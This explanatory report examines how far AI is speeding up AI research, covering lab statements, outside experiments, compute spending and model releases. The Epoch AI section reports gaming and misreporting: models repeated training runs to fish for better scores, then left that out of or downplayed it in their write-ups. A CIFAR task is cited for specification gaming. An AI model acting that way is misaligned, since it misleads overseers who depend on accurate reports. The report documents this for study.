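The project finishes 1.5 times as fast. The formula gives the same answer for the coding alone, with *p* at 0.4 and *s* at 8, because an extra day of review cancels out the day saved on analysis. Even if the AI wrote the code instantly, the project would still take 12 days. Deciding what to try takes as long as before, but its share of the project's time has risen from 15% to 23%.

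The example also shows why researchers can truthfully report a bigger gain than their company gets. The project used to take 14 days of the researcher's own time and now takes 7, so someone who always has another project to work on while experiments run will finish twice as many in a year. But if each project builds on the last, ten in a row still take 130 days, compared with 200 before. Running more projects at once also requires more chips, which may be scarcer than researchers' time.

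Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same project in the same way, but they may not. When code takes little time to write, a team can test an idea thoroughly on a small model before using chips on a large one, or build a tool that shortens the next ten experiments. This could raise the gain well above 1.5. But reorganising the work takes time, and in the meantime the company's code output will grow much more than its research progress.

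### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) states that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI is taking over some components while people remain involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Decrypt also reports that the company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and that Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

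A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, sounded much more impressed. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). But four days earlier, Schock's *Deepmind* (2026) reported that he considered the company still some way from recursive self-improvement, even though agents already controlled part of its compute and planned and evaluated some of the experiments for the next Gemini.

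Differing definitions probably explain part of this. The News International describes recursive self-improvement as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors, which Google DeepMind's agents clearly do. The stricter definition would require AI to do this work without the scientists.

AI could also contribute a great deal without visibly accelerating progress, because research tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas. If progress would have slowed by 20% this year without AI, and AI made research 25% faster, the index would rise at the same rate as last year (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). So a steady trend is good evidence that an explosion has not begun, but much weaker evidence that AI isn't helping. Still, the October report deserves more weight than Kavukcuoglu's comment, because the report is based on measurements, while he gave a general impression of his own company's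 products.

Google DeepMind's finding is also closer to Anthropic's than the headlines suggest. Anthropic estimates an overall speed-up of less than twofold, while Google DeepMind finds no significant speed-up. OpenAI says its agents are "meaningfully accelerating" research but gives no overall figure.

### Tests by outsiders

Outside researchers usually measure how long a task AI can complete. METR rates tasks by how long they take a person and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. By this measure, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks two years later. Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, November 2026) describes a similar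 trend in AI research specifically and reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

Most of these tasks have answers that a program can check. Two experiments in 2026 tested something closer to a researcher's job, which is to work on an open question for months and find something new.

#### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI tested whether a model could invent a training method as good as SDPO, which people had recently invented and which trains a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The test used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the paper that introduced SDPO. Epoch AI gave each model 3,000 hours of GPU time, without internet access, and instructed it to develop a new post-training technique that beat a strong existing one. The models had to come up with the ideas, write the code, run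 the experiments and decide when to stop.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch AI corrected for this and excluded gains that came only from repeating runs. Sol seems to have achieved this by copying methods it already knew. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. When they ran out of ideas, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Scores vary by chance, so doing this raises the reported score even if the method is useless. If scores typically vary by one point from run to run, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention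 them at all. A laboratory that used such agents would have to check everything they reported, which would take up much of the time they saved.

The standard was demanding because Epoch AI chose a method that had worked well enough to be worth copying. Most human researchers with 3,000 GPU-hours would probably fail to invent anything as good. No people took the same test, so it is impossible to say whether a typical researcher would have done better than 15%. Newer models also failed to match SDPO fully. They had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and didn't need an original idea, so their trouble was with implementation. GPT-6 Astra came closest, with a method based on part of SDPO. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several discouraging experiments.

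#### Answering a question from an unpublished paper

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 agents on the research questions behind two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models take on and how well people can control them. The other was about how a model that works with tables of data can detect changes in the data. The teams behind the papers wrote down their research questions without hinting at promising approaches. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, GPUs for experiments and full web access. The teams then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for NeurIPS.

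The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewer of the personas paper called the experiments "bizarre". The other reviewer said that the agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no such signal could exist.

The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU servers, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. The reviewers also noticed that the agents' early hypotheses resembled those the reviewers themselves had started with. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were poor. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

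The agents could also ask other AI systems to review their drafts. Kirgis and colleagues report that the agents' automated reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds and raised many of the faults that human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until what was left was accurate but not worth publishing.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers may have been harsh, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and they had their own answers to the same questions. They had also spent months on those questions, while the agents had six days. But the agents stopped with half their budget left, so the deadline probably wasn't what limited them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

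Anthropic and OpenAI have since released better models, so both experiments are somewhat dated, but a more recent test supports the same conclusion. In November, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reported on a benchmark of 25 machine-learning research challenges, in which agents have 12 hours and must design their own experiments and measures of success. All five models tested fell short of the target.

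### Whether research taste is the remaining gap

Anthropic says that people's advantage is now in research taste, which includes knowing when to give up on an approach. Set against the six phases in Epoch AI's list, the evidence mostly supports this, but it shows some other weaknesses too:

| Phase | What AI can do | What still goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Suggest a better step in many cases where a researcher went astray | People set the priorities at all three developers |
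| Design | Propose sensible hypotheses | Settles on one too early |
| Build | Write most of the code | Longer tasks often need a person to step in |
| Run | Carry out hundreds of experiments and repair the servers | Leaves much of its budget unused |
| Analyse | Find many of the faults in its own work | Trusts weak results, or repeats runs until chance helps |
| Communicate | Produce a complete paper | Dense writing and inflated claims |

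The agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues were given the question and came up with reasonable hypotheses, but they went wrong when they had to judge whether a bad result meant that the idea was bad or only that the test was. A researcher with good taste would have run a better test before giving up. When people say AI lacks taste, they often mean in the earlier steps of choosing a question and proposing a hypothesis.

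Other failures have little to do with taste. Fable 5 recognised that its repeated runs would inflate its score and did them anyway. That is a matter of honesty, or at least of what its training had rewarded, and better taste would not make such a model's reports more trustworthy. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar combination of skill and gaming on a much narrower task, training a small image classifier as fast as possible on one GPU. Fable 5 was the state of the art both at the task and at exploiting loopholes in it.

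AI's lack of taste may not matter much if most progress doesn't require it. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and that in between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is good at this kind of work. If people only had to set directions, which Anthropic puts at a single-digit percentage of the work, each person could steer far more research. By Amdahl's law, if setting directions were 5% of the work and AI did everything else instantly, research could go up to 20 times as fast without any improvement in AI's taste.

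In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) disagree. They expect AI to bring quick gains wherever success is easy to check, such as in making existing models cheaper to run, but they don't think this will lead to broad self-improvement. They also think further bottlenecks may appear even if AI gets better at open-ended research. Both acknowledge that they are well-known sceptics of explosive AI progress, and they recruited collaborators who did not all share their views. The disagreement depends on how much of a frontier developer's progress comes from improving known scores and how much from open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues admit they don't know, and the developers have not published the figures needed to settle it.

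Anthropic suggests that taste may be just another ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, as happened with explaining jokes. The rise from 51% to 64% in five months on choosing the next step is some evidence for this. But it is hard to train a model to have taste, because it can take months to find out whether a research direction was good. If AI reviewers reliably recognised good research, developers could use their grades in training, but so far nobody can tell whether they do. The automated reviewer in the Kirgis experiment rejected every draft, but all the drafts deserved rejection, so the experiment didn't show whether the reviewer could recognise a good one.

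### Compared with other jobs

AI research could be more automated than other work even if AI can't yet do a researcher's whole job. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested whether AI could do the jobs of staff at their own organisation, Epoch AI. They gave six models 11 tasks that staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average score of 65%. Epoch AI's verdict on whether AI could automate its staff's jobs was "not yet". In February, when Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over his own work, AI had failed every task.

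This 65% isn't comparable with the 15% on inventing a training method, so it doesn't show that office work is further along. The 65% is a share of the points on a marking scheme for tasks that staff do routinely, while the 15% is a share of the gain from a successful discovery. Epoch AI's work is also mostly research and writing, so it is a poor stand-in for sales or bookkeeping. Brand and Burnham reviewed tests of other paid digital work, but the tasks in those tests are so self-contained that a high score doesn't mean AI could do the job.

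The best direct comparison may be within OpenAI, where everyone can use the same agents. Its researchers' use of coding agents grew faster than other teams' use. This suggests that, even in a company very enthusiastic about AI, AI is spreading faster through research than through other work, although usage doesn't measure how well the agents perform.

AI can probably do a larger share of the tasks in AI research than in most occupations, mainly because so much of AI research is programming. It is much less clear that AI research is ahead of other programming. Anthropic's 80% figure covers code for its products as well as its research. AI research also has no visible lead in the automation of whole jobs, since AI does not yet do the full job of an AI researcher at any of the three developers or of a staff member at Epoch AI.

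These comparisons suggest that developers can start using AI for research early, but they are little evidence for the stronger claim that developers could hand over research before other work. A better test, which nobody seems to have tried yet, would give the same model a month of an AI researcher's work and a month of an accountant's, and have people in each profession decide whether they would keep using it.

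## What developers have put first so far

OpenAI started selling access to its language models in 2020, so there are several years of evidence about how developers use capable models. Developers used them to serve paying customers first, and that still takes far more compute than research done by AI. It is harder to tell which use matters more to developers, because they say they want automated researchers but have rarely had to give up much to get them.

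### The order in time

These are some of the main dates:

| Date | Use of AI |
|---|---|
| November 2020 | Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins |
| June 2021 | GitHub previews Copilot, which suggests code with a model from OpenAI |
| November 2022 | OpenAI opens ChatGPT to the public |
| 2023 | Anthropic's staff begin to copy short pieces of code from chatbots |
| 2024 | The US military starts using Claude in operations |
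| February 2025 | Anthropic previews Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits whole files |
| April 2026 | Anthropic gives a group of Claude agents an open research problem |
| June 2026 | OpenAI's agents start to put in more workdays than its research staff |
| September 2026 | OpenAI says it has an automated "research intern" |

Customers were using AI for chat and code years before any developer had it carry out a whole piece of research, but that order is weak evidence of what developers prefer. The model OpenAI supplied for the first version of Copilot could suggest the next few lines of a program but could not plan or run an experiment, so OpenAI could not have used it as an automated researcher instead. Developers have had a choice only since about 2025, when agents became able to carry out tasks with many steps. Since then, they have both sold the agents and used them in research.

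AI was used for paid work years before it was used for AI R&D, but an individual model is often used for AI R&D weeks or months before it is used for paid work, because a developer's researchers get access before customers do. For example, Anthropic's researchers were already working with Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, the month before the company announced it.

Coding agents make the order even harder to establish. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Most of them expected AI to become good at programming and then move gradually into research. One researcher at a frontier developer said that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D". Another expected his research tools to be something like Claude Code, but to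 speed him up much more.

A coding agent is both a product and a research assistant, so no one can say how much of its training run was an investment in self-improvement. A developer that cared only about revenue and one that cared only about building a better AI would both have built a coding agent in 2025. They would differ later, in how they divided their chips between running the agent for customers and running it for their own use.

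### How OpenAI divides its compute

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for R&D in 2024 and about $2 billion on inference for customers. The R&D figure combines $3 billion for training with $2 billion for research, since outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes the two. The research amount is partly a guess, because reporters had found $1 billion of research compute in a budget that spread the cost over "multiple years", and Epoch AI assumed two. The figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection. They presumably also leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products, and including that would raise the customers' share.

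In 2025 the balance shifted towards customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the split at roughly even. OpenAI still increased its spending on R&D compute, to a projected $9 billion according to Epoch AI. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, so the 2025 total must have been around $17 billion. That leaves about $8 billion for customers:

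| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | $5 billion | $9 billion | 1.8 times |
| Compute for customers | $1.8 billion | about $8 billion | over 4 times |
| R&D share | 74% | about 53% | |

Research did not shrink as its share fell. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity quadrupled during 2025, partly because each dollar bought more. With four times the capacity, a drop in research's share from three-quarters to half would still leave it with about 2.7 times as much computing as before.

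Much less is known about some of OpenAI's rivals. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to companies with a great many chips, and Epoch AI is unsure even how many the laboratories can use.

OpenAI used most of its 2024 R&D compute for research and experiments, not for the final training runs that produced its models. This matters for recursive self-improvement because an AI researcher would use the compute to run experiments. OpenAI could have AI do much more of its research, without taking chips away from customers, by letting agents plan experiments that people would otherwise have planned.

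### Anthropic's filing and the share for AI-run research

Anthropic's figures come from the documents it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that revenue for July to September was $17.0 billion, up from $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025. Compute and infrastructure cost nearly $10 billion that quarter, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. They cost $433 million in all of 2023.

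These totals don't show how much of Anthropic's spending goes to research, but a separate disclosure comes closer. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how much of their AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how they allocate compute. It also included Anthropic's own figures. AI-driven research used about 12% of the company's R&D compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

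The 12% is a share of research compute only. If Anthropic divided its chips evenly between research and customers, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025, AI-driven research would have had about 6% of the total. Even if Anthropic had used every chip for R&D, the share could not have been above 12%. On the evidence of one week, AI that works on AI is far from first in share of resources at Anthropic.

There seems to be no comparable figure for the other two leading developers, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI has published how many workdays its agents put in, and the head of Google DeepMind has said that agents control part of its compute, but neither statement is enough to calculate a share.

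A figure as low as 6% does not necessarily mean that a developer relies little on AI for its research. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that even after AI has taken over a leading company's research, only 5–10% of the company's compute would run the AI researchers themselves. Their experiments would take 35%, generating training data 20%, and training runs and outside customers about 20% each. A company can run a great many AI researchers on a small share of its chips, so the compute it gives them for experiments is a better guide to how much it relies on them. It is unclear how much of that experimental compute Anthropic's 12% includes.

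The forecast for customers looks more doubtful. In the AI 2027 scenario, a company that puts research first gives customers about a fifth of its compute. OpenAI's customers got about a quarter of its compute in 2024 and nearly half in 2025, so their share was moving away from the forecast. The forecast is for a company that has already automated its research, so these figures don't refute it, but OpenAI would have to reverse the trend quickly to match it.

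### Stated goals

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has described automating scientific discovery as one of the company's main priorities, and Field and colleagues cite his plan for automated researchers that would improve AI further. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had met the first goal, but it had chosen its own definition of an intern, and its system still needed frequent help with longer tasks. OpenAI will find it harder to meet the 2028 goal by choosing a generous definition, because an automated researcher that needed frequent help would look a lot like the intern.

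These goals are good evidence that OpenAI wants to automate AI research, but weaker evidence that it wants this more than it wants customers. Pachocki speaks of scientific discovery in general. A system that could do AI research by itself would presumably be valuable to many companies outside AI, so OpenAI could pursue it as its next big product.

Anthropic's plans are similar, at least as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads its filing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. The wording is Mowshowitz's. If he is right, Anthropic has made the argument from rivalry to its investors by telling them that it needs self-improvement to stay in business.

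Two weeks later Anthropic told investors that recursive self-improvement was close to making a large difference. Its safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. Anthropic meets the threshold when it sees or expects two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the investor filing. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards. On 2 November it said it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

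Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind, how much faster they would make its research, or when. Its determination is a forecast, because it did not consider Mythos 5.2, its newest model at the time, to have met the threshold. It also said it didn't seem close to having a model that could replace its research staff. A company about to sell shares may have reason to sound optimistic about its technology, but it also has reason not to exaggerate in a document that shareholders can sue over.

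Anthropic's next actions will be better evidence of its priorities than the forecast. Its policy calls for recording critical AI-development activity, using AI to look for threats from staff and from AI systems, and testing its models more thoroughly. These measures would make self-improvement safer without stopping it. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

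### What developers have given up

A developer that is short of chips has to choose between customers and research, unless it can pay more for extra compute. Anthropic seems to have done so in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo reports that the company spent $5.0 billion, about half of its compute spending that quarter, on short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts.

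Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the previous one. This does not show that it gave up profit for the sake of a better model, because it would have made a profit without $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Anthropic may also have rented the extra chips to serve customers, whose demand was growing very fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that its annualised revenue grew from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $65 billion by the end of July, while OpenAI's tripled in a year to more than $40 billion.

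Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future purchases and leases over roughly two decades, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. A company would commit to this much only if it expected to grow a great deal. It can decide later whether to use the chips for customers or research, but it has to pay for them either way, which makes it very hard to neglect customers for long.

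The fall in OpenAI's R&D share is probably the best evidence of a real choice, because OpenAI could have given customers less. Instead, it let their share double and its own research share fall by about 20 percentage points. This suggests that OpenAI put paid work ahead of research when the two competed in 2025, although its researchers still had far more compute than before. A company that believed strongly in an early lead could have capped its number of users. But such a company could also have reasoned that a larger business would pay for far more research in 2026, when OpenAI planned to triple its compute budget.

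### Companies founded to build the loop

The clearest case of putting self-improvement first is Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that had nothing to sell when it committed $410 million, most of what it had raised, to computing power. AI R&D came first for it in time, resources and priority. Its founders didn't have to take chips away from anyone, but they also had no customers whose payments might have bought more.

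The $410 million of compute that Recursive Superintelligence bought with most of its money is small next to Anthropic's spending. Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, or $410 million about every four days. If AI-driven research had 6% of Anthropic's compute throughout the third quarter, it used roughly $600 million worth, more than Recursive Superintelligence bought.

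A start-up may still get more out of each chip, for instance by finding a method that works well in small experiments. But the comparison helps to explain why developers that want recursive self-improvement have also built large businesses. Serving paying customers gives them more compute for self-improvement than a company working only on that goal has been able to fund.

### Chinese developers

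People often describe Chinese developers as more interested in applications than in self-improvement. A professor from China whom Field and colleagues interviewed called the country's AI companies "very application oriented" and said they just wanted to use AI to make money. He said that when he wrote about an intelligence explosion on the social network Weibo, people there didn't think it was possible, or thought it was years away. Other interviewees who knew Chinese researchers also reported widespread scepticism.

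This is thin evidence about a large industry. Field and colleagues call their international comparisons speculative, and they heard much the same about Germany and the United Kingdom. The evidence also dates from 2025, when AI did far less of the research than it does now, even at American developers.

Spending gives a rather different impression. Epoch AI examined the R&D compute of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, alongside OpenAI's. Final training runs were a small part of the total at all three. MiniMax and Z.ai seem to have used most of their R&D compute for other work, such as experiments, although their budgets were about a tenth the size of OpenAI's or less. A company that only wanted a cheap model to build products on might instead have copied known methods and spent mostly on the final run.

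This shows that the Chinese companies do a lot of research, but not that AI carries it out or that they are aiming for a self-improvement loop. Both also let anyone download models they have trained, which would be odd if they meant those models to give them a lead. A smaller developer may have other reasons to release its models, such as attracting users it couldn't afford to serve itself. Overall, the description of Chinese developers as application-minded is plausible but poorly supported.

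### What researchers expected developers to keep

A developer could make AI research its priority by keeping its best models for itself, as the fictional OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to be interviewed and asked the 25 who agreed whether they expected this. They found seven through a search of the literature, eight through workshops at two leading conferences, and ten through recommendations and personal contacts, including contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers. Seven worked at frontier developers and four had done so before. Nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

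The paper gives two figures for how many expected internal use, and they count different things:

- Of all 25, 17 expected AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities to be *increasingly* reserved for companies or governments, where the public would not see them.
- Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about what AI companies would do with models that can do AI research, ten expected the companies to keep them internal. Four expected a public release, and six said it would depend on things like the company or the government.

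The 17 is a count of views about a trend, while the ten is about whether a particular kind of model goes on sale, so a researcher can belong to the 17 but not the ten. Someone might think, for example, that companies will hold back more and more of what they have while still selling a weaker version of each model.

Neither says much about what AI researchers in general believe, since the sample was small and far from random. One of the authors worked out the categories of argument alone, and Claude sorted the interviews for the charts, so nobody can say how often a second reader would have agreed. The reasons people gave are more useful than the percentages. These are the numbers of interviews in which each reason came up:

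| Reason to keep models internal | Interviews | Reason to release them | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive advantage | 12 | Need for revenue and investment | 10 |
| Scarce compute | 10 | Government intervention | 7 |
| Security, or fear of copying | 6 | Business model and culture | 6 |
| | | Value in customers' specialised work | 4 |
| | | Secrets leak anyway | 3 |

One person could give reasons on both sides, so the table doesn't count votes.

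The most specific argument is about compute. One former employee of a frontier developer suggested that $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in AI researchers' salaries. For a rough comparison with serving customers, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If half of that spending served customers, each $100,000 spent on them brought in about $360,000.

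By this comparison, research would be nearly three times as good a use of a chip. But if that were true of every chip, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to give AI-driven research much more than 12% of its R&D compute. The tenfold return probably holds only for the first few racks, until the company has enough AI researchers for the experiments it can run.

The need for revenue is a serious objection to the idea that developers would use AI to improve AI first, though a rich company can ignore that need for a while. A start-up founder told Field and colleagues that developers have to raise another $20 billion every year, so they have to show growth. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. At the third quarter's rate of compute spending, about $40 billion a year, that would last more than three years without any sales. If compute spending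 kept growing fourfold each year, the money would last only about 15 months, not counting salaries. So Anthropic could afford to hold one model back for a few months, but not to stop selling while it waited for returns from using AI to improve AI.

### Releases in 2026

So far, the forecast of public release has been more accurate than that of secrecy. The interviews defined the systems in question broadly, as AI that can meaningfully contribute to building frontier models. By 2026, Claude and OpenAI's coding agents met that definition, and Anthropic and OpenAI were selling them. Outside researchers could test Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on AI research because anyone with an account could pay to use them.

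Mythos Preview is the main exception. Anthropic limited access to selected organisations in April, and in June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. The delay of a few months was not unusual. Field and colleagues mention that OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Fable 5 came with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, an approach similar to the restricted versions that some interviewees had expected developers to sell.

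Anthropic's stated reason for holding back Mythos Preview was security, because the model was good at hacking. Security came up in only six interviews. Competition and scarce compute may also have played a part, but the company's explanation did not depend on them. No government forced Anthropic to make the model public, which seven interviewees had thought possible. One had imagined the FBI raiding a developer that kept such a system to itself.

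These releases can't settle the matter, because the people who expected secrecy may have been thinking of a much stronger system that could run a research programme by itself. No developer says it has one. Developers would also have more reason to withhold a model that doubled the pace of research than one that only saved researchers some time. And a developer nearly always has a better model than the ones it sells, if only because a new model takes time to test. Outsiders often can't tell how long a company's researchers had been using a model before its release.

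Developers have been more willing to hide what they know than to withhold their models. METR reviewed Anthropic's evidence on how fast its research was accelerating, with access to non-public material. Zinner reports that METR could not pass on Anthropic's forecasts for future models, among other things. Anthropic said it had removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is the competitive motive that came up most often in the interviews, and Anthropic acted on it while still selling its models to anyone who would pay, including people who work for its rivals.
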